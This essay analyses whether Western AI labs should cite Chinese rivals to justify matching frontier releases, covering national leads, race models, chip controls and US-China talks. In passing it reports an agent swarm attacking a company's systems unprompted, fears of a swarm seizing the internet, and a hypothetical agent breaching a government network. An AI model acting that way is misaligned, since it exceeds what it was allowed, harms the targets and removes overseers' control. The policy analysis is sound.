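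A lab that worries both about speeding up the whole field and about leaving China ahead could still defend parity as a compromise. That position is coherent, but only the first worry gives the lab a reason to stop at parity. Anyone checking compliance should therefore ask a company that cites China to justify matching a model whether it would also cite China to justify exceeding one. If it would, the company will keep to its limit only while doing so is convenient.

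### A country's lead and one company's restraint

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Trump are all comparing countries. America's lead is the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one:

$$L = \max_{a \in \text{US}} c_a - \max_{k \in K} c_k$$

Here $c$ is a lab's best score and $K$ is the group of Chinese labs. In the earlier example, suppose the three Western labs, at 90, 84 and 80, are all American and the Chinese lab is at 82. The American lead is 8 points. If Lab B or Lab C holds back, the lead stays at 8. If Lab A had never built its model, the lead would have been 2. So only the leading lab's restraint can reduce the national lead, by at most that lab's margin over the runner-up.

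In January 2025, OpenAI was already selling o1, so a Western lab with a model as good as R1 could not have widened America's lead by releasing it or narrowed the lead by holding it back. In the test case, $\Delta p$ was therefore about zero, whatever one thinks of the Chinese government.

Even the leader gives up less than the example suggests if its rule limits only releases. The military advantages that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic describe go to whoever can use a model, and a government can use a model that hasn't been released to the public. When Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general sale, it gave selected partners access. The makers of Firefox used the model and fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The country still got much of the benefit, and Chinese labs had no public model to distil.

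If every American lab adopts the matching rule, none of them can release a model better than the current best until a lab outside the arrangement does, and that lab might well be Chinese. The second premise is then hard to deny. A drafter can reasonably say that one company's matching rule does the country little harm, but cannot recommend the same rule to the whole industry on that ground.

Anthropic has a reply even for the single company, which is that a lab loses more than sales when it falls behind. It can no longer study the newest systems, and other labs stop copying its safety practices. The point about research has limited force here, because a matching rule allows a lab to train and study models it doesn't release. (A lab that earns less can also afford less training, so the point has some force.)

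*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei's account of how Anthropic influences other companies, from a follow-up to the September essay. Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done it, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The post adds that, as Amodei admits, a lab can have this kind of influence from second place or a tie for first. A matching rule allows both. Losing influence is a good reason not to fall far behind other American labs, which compete for the same recruits, but it has little to do with China.

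### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei now wants all the American labs to show restraint at once. In July 2026 he was one of more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics called the signatories naive about China and asked why the industry needed the government to stop work it could stop itself.

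Amodei's September essay answers both complaints in part. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone having asked them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposes three steps:

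1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

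Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which does not slow anything down. The step is meant to make later promises checkable, but whether it will do so is disputed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors have power because the law places them in banks. He expects evaluators who work at Anthropic for a fraction of its salaries to end up applying for jobs there. He also objects that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which he thinks is winning the race. According to thezvi, evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the labs promised.

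For the second step, Amodei prefers regulation covering all US frontier companies, since it applies even to those that won't cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that such rules would protect established companies from new ones. They may, but a law that slows every American lab also avoids the weakness of a private matching rule, under which the restrained company mostly loses its place to another American company.

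The third step would remove the conflict if it worked, because nobody gains a lead when everyone slows down. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, describes a ladder of possible agreements, starting with bans on particular dangerous uses, then testing for acute risks, a global standards body and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei thinks a broad limit on the pace of development would be much harder to get, because the reward for cheating would be so large. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* doubts even the limit on self-improvement. Satellites could count missiles for the arms treaties of the Cold War, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

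### How much delay the lead can pay for

Kumari reports Amodei's argument that, until there is such an agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, since Chinese projects could move ahead if they slowed by more. But Amodei also hopes for "an extra year or two" to make models safe before they reach critical levels of capability. The lead is currently too short to allow that. Most estimates for 2026 put it between four and seven months, and even CAISI's measurement was only eight.

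The limit is stricter than it needs to be if Chinese labs depend on American ones. Say that American labs normally make one month of progress per month and slow to a speed $v$ below 1. As in the last section, let $s$ be the share of Chinese labs' speed that comes from American models and ideas, so that they slow to $1-s+sv$. Each month the lead then shrinks by the difference between the two speeds, $(1-s)(1-v)$, and a lead of $L$ months lasts for

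$$T = \frac{L}{(1-s)(1-v)}$$

In that time American progress has fallen behind its normal schedule by $(1-v)T$ months, so the total delay is

$$(1-v)\,T = \frac{L}{1-s}$$

The total delay doesn't depend on the speed $v$, so a gentle slowdown and a sudden stop produce the same total delay. If American labs have a six-month lead and run at half speed, and $s$ is one half, the lead lasts 24 months and the total delay is 12 months.

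| American lead | Delay if Chinese labs gain nothing from American ones | Delay if a quarter of their speed comes from American ones | Delay if half of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |

Amodei's limit is the first column of figures. The others are somewhat optimistic, because the help from American models would fade only gradually.

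ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar range using a different method. It starts with an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, leaving roughly the lag that Epoch AI observed. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If that is right, and American labs stopped entirely, Chinese labs might need a little over a year to reach the same point on their own. That would cover the shorter end of Amodei's "year or two" but not the longer. The distillation figure is the least certain, because IFP had little to calibrate it on besides experiments such as DeepSeek's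 with R1.

The same estimate implies that American labs could slow down by cutting their computing power without losing much of their lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If American labs halved their computing power, they would suffer a one-time loss of about three months, provided that both sides' computing power kept growing at the same rate afterwards.

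ChinaTalk also considers American labs that develop models at full speed but wait longer to release them, which is the case most like a matching rule. If following American models puts Chinese labs about six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American labs hold their models for another six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new material to learn from. The real gap between the countries might stay the same or even grow, although the gap between released models would look smaller. The mtslive blog post *America First* suggests much the same but calls it speculation. The effect depends on all the leading American labs waiting.

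The Patriot Post quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying a month earlier that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. A month is a seventh to a quarter of a four-to-seven-month lead, so he is right that it isn't trivial. But he was talking about government policy, which would delay every American company, and he didn't account for what Chinese labs learn from American releases.

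### Chip controls instead of releases

Amodei's solution is to widen the American lead. He wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger action against smuggling, the remote use of foreign data centres and the theft of model weights. He also wants to stop unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he thinks these measures could widen the lead over three to five years. In the follow-up essay he backed three bills on chips.

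These measures are an alternative to matching because they make a Chinese lead less likely without requiring any Western lab to release a model. Amodei responded to R1 in January 2025 by writing that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", as ChinaTalk quotes him. A lab can't impose export controls, but it can lobby for them while holding its own models back.

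There is good evidence that chips are where China is weakest. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that China "meaningfully lags only on" computing power, specifically on making AI chips at the scale it needs. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also notes that executives at Chinese labs name the chip shortage as a main constraint. But several years of export controls have not visibly widened Chinese models' lag, which has averaged seven months since 2023. Anthropic blames smuggling, rented chips abroad and distillation. If that is right, the 12-to-24-month lead it hopes for depends on closing gaps that three administrations have left open.

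Labs can act against distillation themselves, and they have more reason to do so now. ChinaTalk describes a campaign by Alibaba, reported in September 2026, that collected 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the total in Anthropic's February accusation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. ChinaTalk doubts that these defences will hold, because Chinese resellers provide access through foreign proxies, and a customer who uses a model to write software can still see each action it takes. If the defences worked, though, a lab could release a model without giving its rivals much to copy.

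The New Indian Express objects that Amodei wants America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible because a lead depends on both sides' speeds, and the controls are meant to slow China more than pacing slows America. The timing is a bigger problem. Amodei fears a disaster within 6 to 12 months, but his remedies would take three to five years to have their full effect. A lead of 12 to 24 months would allow the year or two of delay he wants, but on Anthropic's own timetable America might not have that lead until 2028, and until then the labs can delay only as long as their existing lead allows.

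The New Indian Express also describes a mathematical model of a two-country race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and doubt about whether there is a prize at all. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the other side sprints to catch up. The researchers find that the sprint ends when the side behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply does not end it. However, the model describes what a country wants to do, and chip controls limit what it is able to do, so they could slow a sprint without ending it. That would be enough for Amodei's purpose.

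Anthropic competes with Chinese labs to sell models, so its business benefits both from controls that hold those labs back and from permission to keep up with them. This is no reason to reject either policy, but a company that uses the Chinese threat to ask for controls and then to excuse its own releases gives up nothing in either case.

### Doubts about the premises

Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he complains that nobody says what it means to lead. A country can be ahead in benchmark scores, hacking, robots, factories or the use of AI in government, and different countries can lead in each. AI-driven drones also need minerals, engineers, factories and supply lines. He argues that a lead matters when it creates a specific gap that changes what one side can do to the other, such as an ability to break into American weapons systems in ways America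 can neither detect nor repair.

Anthropic's paper partly answers this by dividing the competition into four parts: how capable the models are, how widely each country uses them at home, how well it sells them abroad, and how stable it remains through the economic changes. Anthropic puts capability first because it drives the rest, and expects a military to deploy a new capability within weeks. But Anthropic concedes that China could overcome weaker models by adopting AI faster. In that case, a Western lab could match every Chinese model and the West could still fall behind. A company citing a Chinese lead should therefore have to name the skill and the size of the gap.

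The second premise is weak when the restraint would delay a lab only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times China's computing power, worth a lead of one to two years, and argues that safety rules would change that lead so little that it's unclear whether they would shorten or lengthen it. Measured leads are shorter, presumably because Chinese labs make up part of the difference by copying, but testing a model for a few weeks would still use up only a small part of them. The argument is much less convincing for a matching rule, since a lab that waits for a rival to go first may wait for many months. To show that matching would also have little effect on America's lead, one has to add that other American labs would carry on while that lab waited.

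Astral Codex Ten also doubts that China is running the same race as America. It describes China's plan as "fast follow", which means accepting models one or two years behind America's for about a decade while catching up in chips. Meanwhile, China would use its lead in manufacturing to put AI into robots, drones and factories. The blog says Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* likewise describes Chinese labs as focused on efficiency and low running costs.

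If so, American restraint is less likely to hand China the lead, because nobody there is spending what it would take to get far in front. But the labs that Brookings describes economise because they lack chips and money and want to keep pace with American labs. A lab seven months behind can also pass a leader that stops, even if it never set out to win. Chinese labs' goals can change too. Aschenbrenner compares China with Google, which looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but decided to compete and was a serious rival a year and a half later. The objection is a fair reason to expect Chinese labs to stay behind for now, but it doesn't justify relying on that during a pause of several years.

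The remaining dispute is over how much worse a Chinese lead would be. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that authoritarian rule concerns how a country treats its own people and doesn't make it a threat to others. It notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's use of AI. Anthropic can respond by citing China's conduct abroad, including the hacking of foreign governments and the sale of surveillance technology to other autocrats. This is real evidence of danger to other countries, but it falls far short of showing that China would use a lead to dominate the world. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what the Communist Party intends. He argues that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end, and that this risk is too great to rely on trust.

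A lab's nationality matters less when the danger is losing control of AI. Amodei says that Chinese projects would either lose control of AI or gain military dominance. Bauschard thinks he contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it would obey the Chinese state, but Amodei allows for both possibilities. The risk of losing control is a reason to fear any careless lab. It favours an American lead only if American labs are more careful, and the swarm that helped to change Amodei's mind belonged to OpenAI, an American lab.

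## Judging whether matching Chinese labs starts a race

A lab that counts Chinese developers as rivals may intensify the competition it cites as its reason for keeping up. If labs on each side treat the other side's releases as permission for their own, both may release models that neither would have released alone. Two American labs can escalate in the same way, but they have more ways to stop. They can buy access to each other's models and hire each other's staff, and Congress could pass a law that binds both.

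Much of this doesn't apply between countries. A European regulator can set conditions on what OpenAI and DeepSeek offer in Europe, but no single government can bind both companies at home. Chinese companies also have trouble using American models, which is why DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of running its own tests. An American lab that falls behind another American lab loses customers, but many people in Washington would treat falling behind a Chinese lab as a military danger.

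### A model in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically when such competition becomes dangerous. In their model, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

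A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If every team picks the same level of safety, each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises that chance by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each extra win is worth $se$ to it, because it gets $s$ where it would have got $s(1-e)$. But the cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

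$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\quad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu$ is at least as large as $en$, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is $1-\mu/(en)$, and doubling the number of teams $n$ raises it as much as doubling the enmity $e$.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With $\mu=2$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

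| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Ten teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% | 65% |
| Ten teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Knowledge increases the danger in every row, because a team that knows it is weak or that a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. This is a drawback for matching rules, which require labs to study each other's models closely.

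The finding that more teams mean more danger has one exception, which occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. A larger field is then more likely to include a team strong enough to be careful and still win. At an enmity of 0.5, though, ten teams are safer than five only when the chance of disaster is already below 0.1%.

### How well the model fits American and Chinese labs

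DeepSeek competes whether or not anyone lists it as a rival, so listing it doesn't change the number of teams in the race, $n$. The list can affect only how labs treat one another.

Enmity is where the border matters most. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams are equally hostile to one another, and they mention varying the enmity as a possible refinement. In the simplest case this is easy to do. A team that gains a win is equally likely to take it from any of the others, so $e$ becomes the team's average enmity. Take five American and five Chinese labs, each with an enmity of 0.2 towards labs at home and 0.8 towards labs abroad. The average for each lab is

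$$\bar e=\frac{4\times 0.2+5\times 0.8}{9}\approx 0.53$$

In this example, with $\mu=2$, the five American labs on their own would take every precaution. Doubling the number of labs to ten would not change that if enmity were 0.2 between all of them. With the extra hostility between the two countries' labs, safety falls to 0.375 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 62.5%.

A company has little influence over US-China relations, but it can choose how to justify its matching rule. A rule to match the best released model, whoever made it, gives Chinese readers less cause for alarm than one that presents Chinese progress as a threat. The company loses nothing by leaving the national-competition argument out of the text.

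The model's assumption that only first place counts fits less well. OpenAI kept its customers after R1, and DeepSeek stayed in business after o3. Some Chinese scholars also reject the aim of finishing first. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* summarises an essay by Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who wants China to keep rough parity in the most urgent areas instead of trying to crush its opponent. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di describes a pragmatic Chinese path of specialised, useful systems, and wants as many countries as possible to adopt them. Neither scholar speaks for the labs, and DeepSeek's founder has said that his goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

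Unlike the teams in the theoretical model, the labs don't have independent capabilities, because Chinese labs learn from American AI models, partly through distillation. There is also no single finishing line. Labs release a new AI model every few months and can change course after an accident, whereas the teams in the theoretical model choose their precautions once.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that AI needs some safety to be effective in the real world. This is true of reliability, because customers soon notice if a coding agent deletes their files. It is much less true of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, because ordinary customers never encounter it. Competition is therefore most likely to weaken the protections that matter most to outsiders.

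### Longer lists and higher ceilings

Counting more labs as rivals tends to raise the ceiling, even without any hostility. If labs' best released scores are independent draws from the same bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. With a standard deviation of 5 points, going from five rivals to ten raises the expected ceiling by about 1.9 points.

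Weaker labs raise the expected best by less. If the five new rivals are on average one standard deviation worse than the original five, the expected best rises only from 1.16 to about 1.23, an increase of less than half a point. Chinese labs in 2026 were closer to this case because they trailed several American labs.

The same arithmetic applies to measurement errors. Suppose all the models are equally good, but each one's test score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. A matching rule sets the ceiling at the highest measured score, which tends to belong to the most overrated model. On average, the ceiling is about 2.3 points too high with five rivals and 3.1 with ten, so adding labs loosens the limit even if none of them has a better model.

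### Labs that overestimate each other

Such errors can compound. Suppose Lab A has the best model, which scores 80, but Lab B thinks that model scores 82. B releases a model that scores 82 and believes it has only matched A. A then overestimates B's model by the same amount and releases one that scores 84. If the labs keep taking turns, ten releases raise the frontier from 80 to 100, although neither lab meant to lead. In general, if each lab overestimates the other's model by $b$ points, $k$ releases raise the frontier by $kb$ points.

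Errors in both directions raise the frontier on average, because a high estimate moves it up and a low one leaves it where it was. If B starts at 78 and each estimate is equally likely to be two points too high or two points too low, the frontier rises by about seven points on average over ten turns.

The spiral requires two labs that can both reach the level they are aiming for. In late 2026 Chinese labs mostly couldn't reach the American level, so a spiral over overall capability was more likely among American labs. A spiral between American and Chinese labs is more likely to start over a single skill, such as front-end coding, where Kimi K3 beat American models in July.

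Once it starts there, the mistakes are harder to correct. An American lab can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, but not Alibaba's best Qwen models, which are closed. If it relies on the developer's own figures, it may be badly wrong, as the gap between DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro and CAISI's suggests. Chinese labs have a harder job because they struggle to test even the American models on sale and can only guess about those that American labs hold back.

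A lab also has little reason to check whether it has overestimated a Chinese model, because a high estimate raises the lab's own ceiling and strengthens its case in Washington for tighter export controls. Two American labs could settle a disagreement about scores through an evaluator they both trust, but an American and a Chinese lab have no such evaluator. CAISI is part of the same government department that writes the export controls on chips. Whoever drafts the American lab's commitment can still stop the spiral without the Chinese lab's cooperation by setting the ceiling at the low end of the range of estimates. In the example, subtracting two points from every estimate would be enough.

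### What labs did after R1

The weeks after R1's release are a rough test of how labs respond when a foreign rival catches up, though no lab was following a matching rule at the time. On 27 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called R1 impressive, promised "much better models" and wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

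This looks like a race, but OpenAI had planned the release well before R1. It had previewed o3-mini on 20 December 2024 and said that it would launch around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman wrote that the release was a couple of weeks away, and it came exactly two weeks later. The plans for other models can be compared with what happened in the same way:

| Model or product | What the developer had said before R1 | What happened in 2025 |
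|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | Due around the end of January | Released on 31 January |
| OpenAI's full o3 | Due shortly after o3-mini | Dropped as a separate product in February, then released on 16 April |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Experimental version already available | Updated on 21 January |
| xAI's Grok 3 | Due by the end of 2024 | Released on 17 February |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | No public date | Released on 2 February |
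| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No public date | Released on 24 February |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max | No public date | Released on 29 January |

The full o3 came out late. OpenAI had already announced its scores, so the model should have come out early if R1 had sped up frontier development. Google's update came one day after R1, too soon to be a response. Deep Research (an agent that searches the web and writes reports) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no announced release dates, so their developers may have brought them forward. But companies need months to train and test a large model, so R1 could have changed the release dates of nearly finished models but not their quality.

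R1 had a clearer effect on price and access. DeepSeek let people use R1 free in its chatbot, and on 23 January Altman announced that ChatGPT's free users would get o3-mini, their first reasoning model. DeepSeek also showed users R1's full reasoning, and on 6 February OpenAI began to show more of o3-mini's reasoning. Both changes came soon after R1's release and gave customers something DeepSeek already offered, so R1 is at least a likely cause.

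R1 probably also contributed to OpenAI's return to open weights. On 31 January Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. In March OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model, and on 5 August it released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. By OpenAI's account, the larger one was nearly as good at reasoning as o4-mini, a commercial model from April, so this response to R1 did not advance the frontier.

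The hastiest response to DeepSeek's R1 seems to have come from another Chinese company, Alibaba. It released Qwen2.5-Max on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday, and claimed that the model beat DeepSeek V3. Alibaba had trained the model on more than 20 trillion tokens, which takes far longer than the nine days since R1, so R1 can at most have changed the release date. Whether a Western lab counted Chinese labs as rivals would have made no difference to Alibaba's decision.

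The race model predicts how safely labs will act, and release dates are only indirect evidence of their safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, but the competitors it named were Meta, Google and xAI. Labs evidently trade safety for speed, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, but competition from American rivals alone may be enough to explain this.

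### The case for counting Chinese labs anyway

A strict matching rule cannot by itself raise the frontier, whether the rival is American or Chinese. The frontier rises only through a measurement error or a lab not bound by the rule. Errors do more harm under the looser promise to hold back only while leading, because overestimating one Chinese model can end the restraint altogether.

Leaving Chinese labs off the list doesn't stop them either. In the race model, with ten teams, an enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4. If one lab ignores the five foreign teams and chooses 0.8, as it would in a field of five, its chance of winning falls from 10% to about 1%. The chance of disaster falls only from 60% to 59.6%, because nearly all the danger comes from teams that the lab can't influence by ignoring them.

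Matching can still speed up other labs. A company that releases a model as good as the leader's takes some of the leader's customers, and the leader may then hurry its next model. DeepSeek did this to OpenAI, and Altman responded by promising to bring releases forward. But the full o3 came out late, so there is little evidence that the promise sped up the frontier. A matching lab's release would have the same effect on the leader whether it cited DeepSeek or Google as the lab it was matching, unless DeepSeek's model was the only one that permitted the release.

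The danger of a race is therefore a weak reason to leave Chinese labs off the list of rivals under a strict rule. It is a better reason to measure their models cautiously and avoid hostile language. It is also a reason to seek agreements that cover all the labs, since one lab's restraint achieves so little. Such agreements would need Beijing's cooperation.

### How Beijing read Amodei's plan

Chinese officials and newspapers responded more to the chip controls Dario Amodei wanted than to the slowdown he proposed alongside them in his September 2026 essay. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

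The state-run tabloid Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reports that the tabloid's editorial argued that excluding China from global AI innovation would itself raise the risk of losing control of the technology. China Daily compared the cooperation among American companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily also backed talks with Washington on AI safety, and that Chinese standards officials worry about AI going beyond human control too.

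*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times report carried by People's Daily, includes criticisms from three Chinese commentators. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, said Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that global pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains political weight and a higher valuation when people see its AI as deciding the fate of nations.

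These state outlets chose commentators who agreed with them. But American critics had already raised the same suspicion about Anthropic's motives, and Xiang describes a real difficulty. KPBS quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute making a similar point, that Beijing is bound to ask what cooperation on safety would look like while America restricts China's access to computing power.

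Chinese officials have voiced a similar fear about American AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in an essay that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, which threatened China's critical infrastructure. He cited the capabilities of American companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Since Amodei fears what a Chinese lab would do with such tools if it were ahead, this counts as high enmity on both sides in the race model.

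None of the reported criticism concerns limits that an American company sets on its own releases. A matching rule alone would therefore give Beijing little to object to. But if the company also lobbies for chip controls, Chinese readers are likely to see the rule as part of an attempt to contain China, whatever the company intended.

### The US-China dialogue

Direct talks between the two governments are another way to reduce the danger. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which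 are nearly identical. In them, the governments promised another exchange by November on the technology's risks and benefits, but did not promise any limit on what labs may train or release.

Beijing wants more than talks with the United States. Asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

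The incident channel is the more concrete part of the plan. If an AI agent from an American lab broke into a Chinese government network without being told to, Beijing might take this for an attack, and the channel would let Washington explain. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree on which ones to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

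An exchange of test methods would be the more useful part for matching. Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If American and Chinese testers used the same methods and could reproduce each other's results, labs would be less likely to overestimate one another, which would slow the spiral of mistaken matches. Labs that really aim only to match need accurate scores for their rivals' models. Knowing more about rivals' capabilities can increase danger in the race model, but the teams in that model are trying to finish first.

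Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, an idea he had earlier dismissed, but he didn't say what they would cover or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue that month.

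The competition over chips continued throughout. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers in the week of the summit. After the September summit, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that its limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to America in AI to believe it can catch up.

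Contacts between the two armed forces have also increased. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss communication in a crisis, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In early December Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami. A lab deciding on a release then could not cite any agreed capability limit or shared test results, so it still had to measure Chinese models itself.

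## Judging whether an open Chinese release makes matching safer

A Western lab can defend matching on the grounds that it adds little marginal risk, an argument that doesn't depend on national rivalry. Once DeepSeek had published R1's weights, anyone who wanted to misuse a model of that level already had one. If a Western lab then released an equally capable model with good filters, it would give attackers very little they lacked.

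### What a guarded model adds

The marginal risk of a model is the chance of some harm with the model minus the chance without it:

$$\text{marginal risk} = P(\text{harm with the new model}) - P(\text{harm without it})$$

Researchers developed the idea of measuring the risk a model adds for a debate about whether developers should publish weights at all. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) considers one route to harm at a time, such as a cyberattack. It assesses how much risk and protection exist before the open model appears, then what the model adds. The answer depends on the baseline, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) mentions two, closed models and older technologies. A Western lab that cites R1 reverses the comparison by using the open model as the baseline for its own new closed model.

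An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose an attacker who uses the open Chinese model succeeds 4% of the time. The new Western model is somewhat better at the dangerous task, and an attacker with free use of it would succeed 6% of the time. But its safeguards stop 95% of attackers, who fall back on the open model. The overall success rate is then

$$0.05\times 6\% + 0.95\times 4\% = 4.1\%$$

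The new model adds 0.1 percentage points. Had the open model not existed, and had attackers succeeded 1% of the time without it, the same calculation gives 1.25%, so the new model would have added 0.25 points. In general, if $b$ is the success rate without the new model, $m$ the rate for someone who can use it freely, and $g$ the share of attackers its safeguards stop, the new model adds

$$(1-g)(m-b)$$

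| What attackers already have | Success without the new model | With the new model and its safeguards | With the new model and no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open model | 4% | 4.1% | 6% |
| No comparable model | 1% | 1.25% | 6% |

The open model cuts the Western lab's added risk by more than half, but it does so by making the world more dangerous. Attackers succeed 4.1% of the time in the top row, more than three times the 1.25% in the bottom row. A lab that reports only the 0.1 points describes its own release accurately but leaves out most of what the public would want to know.

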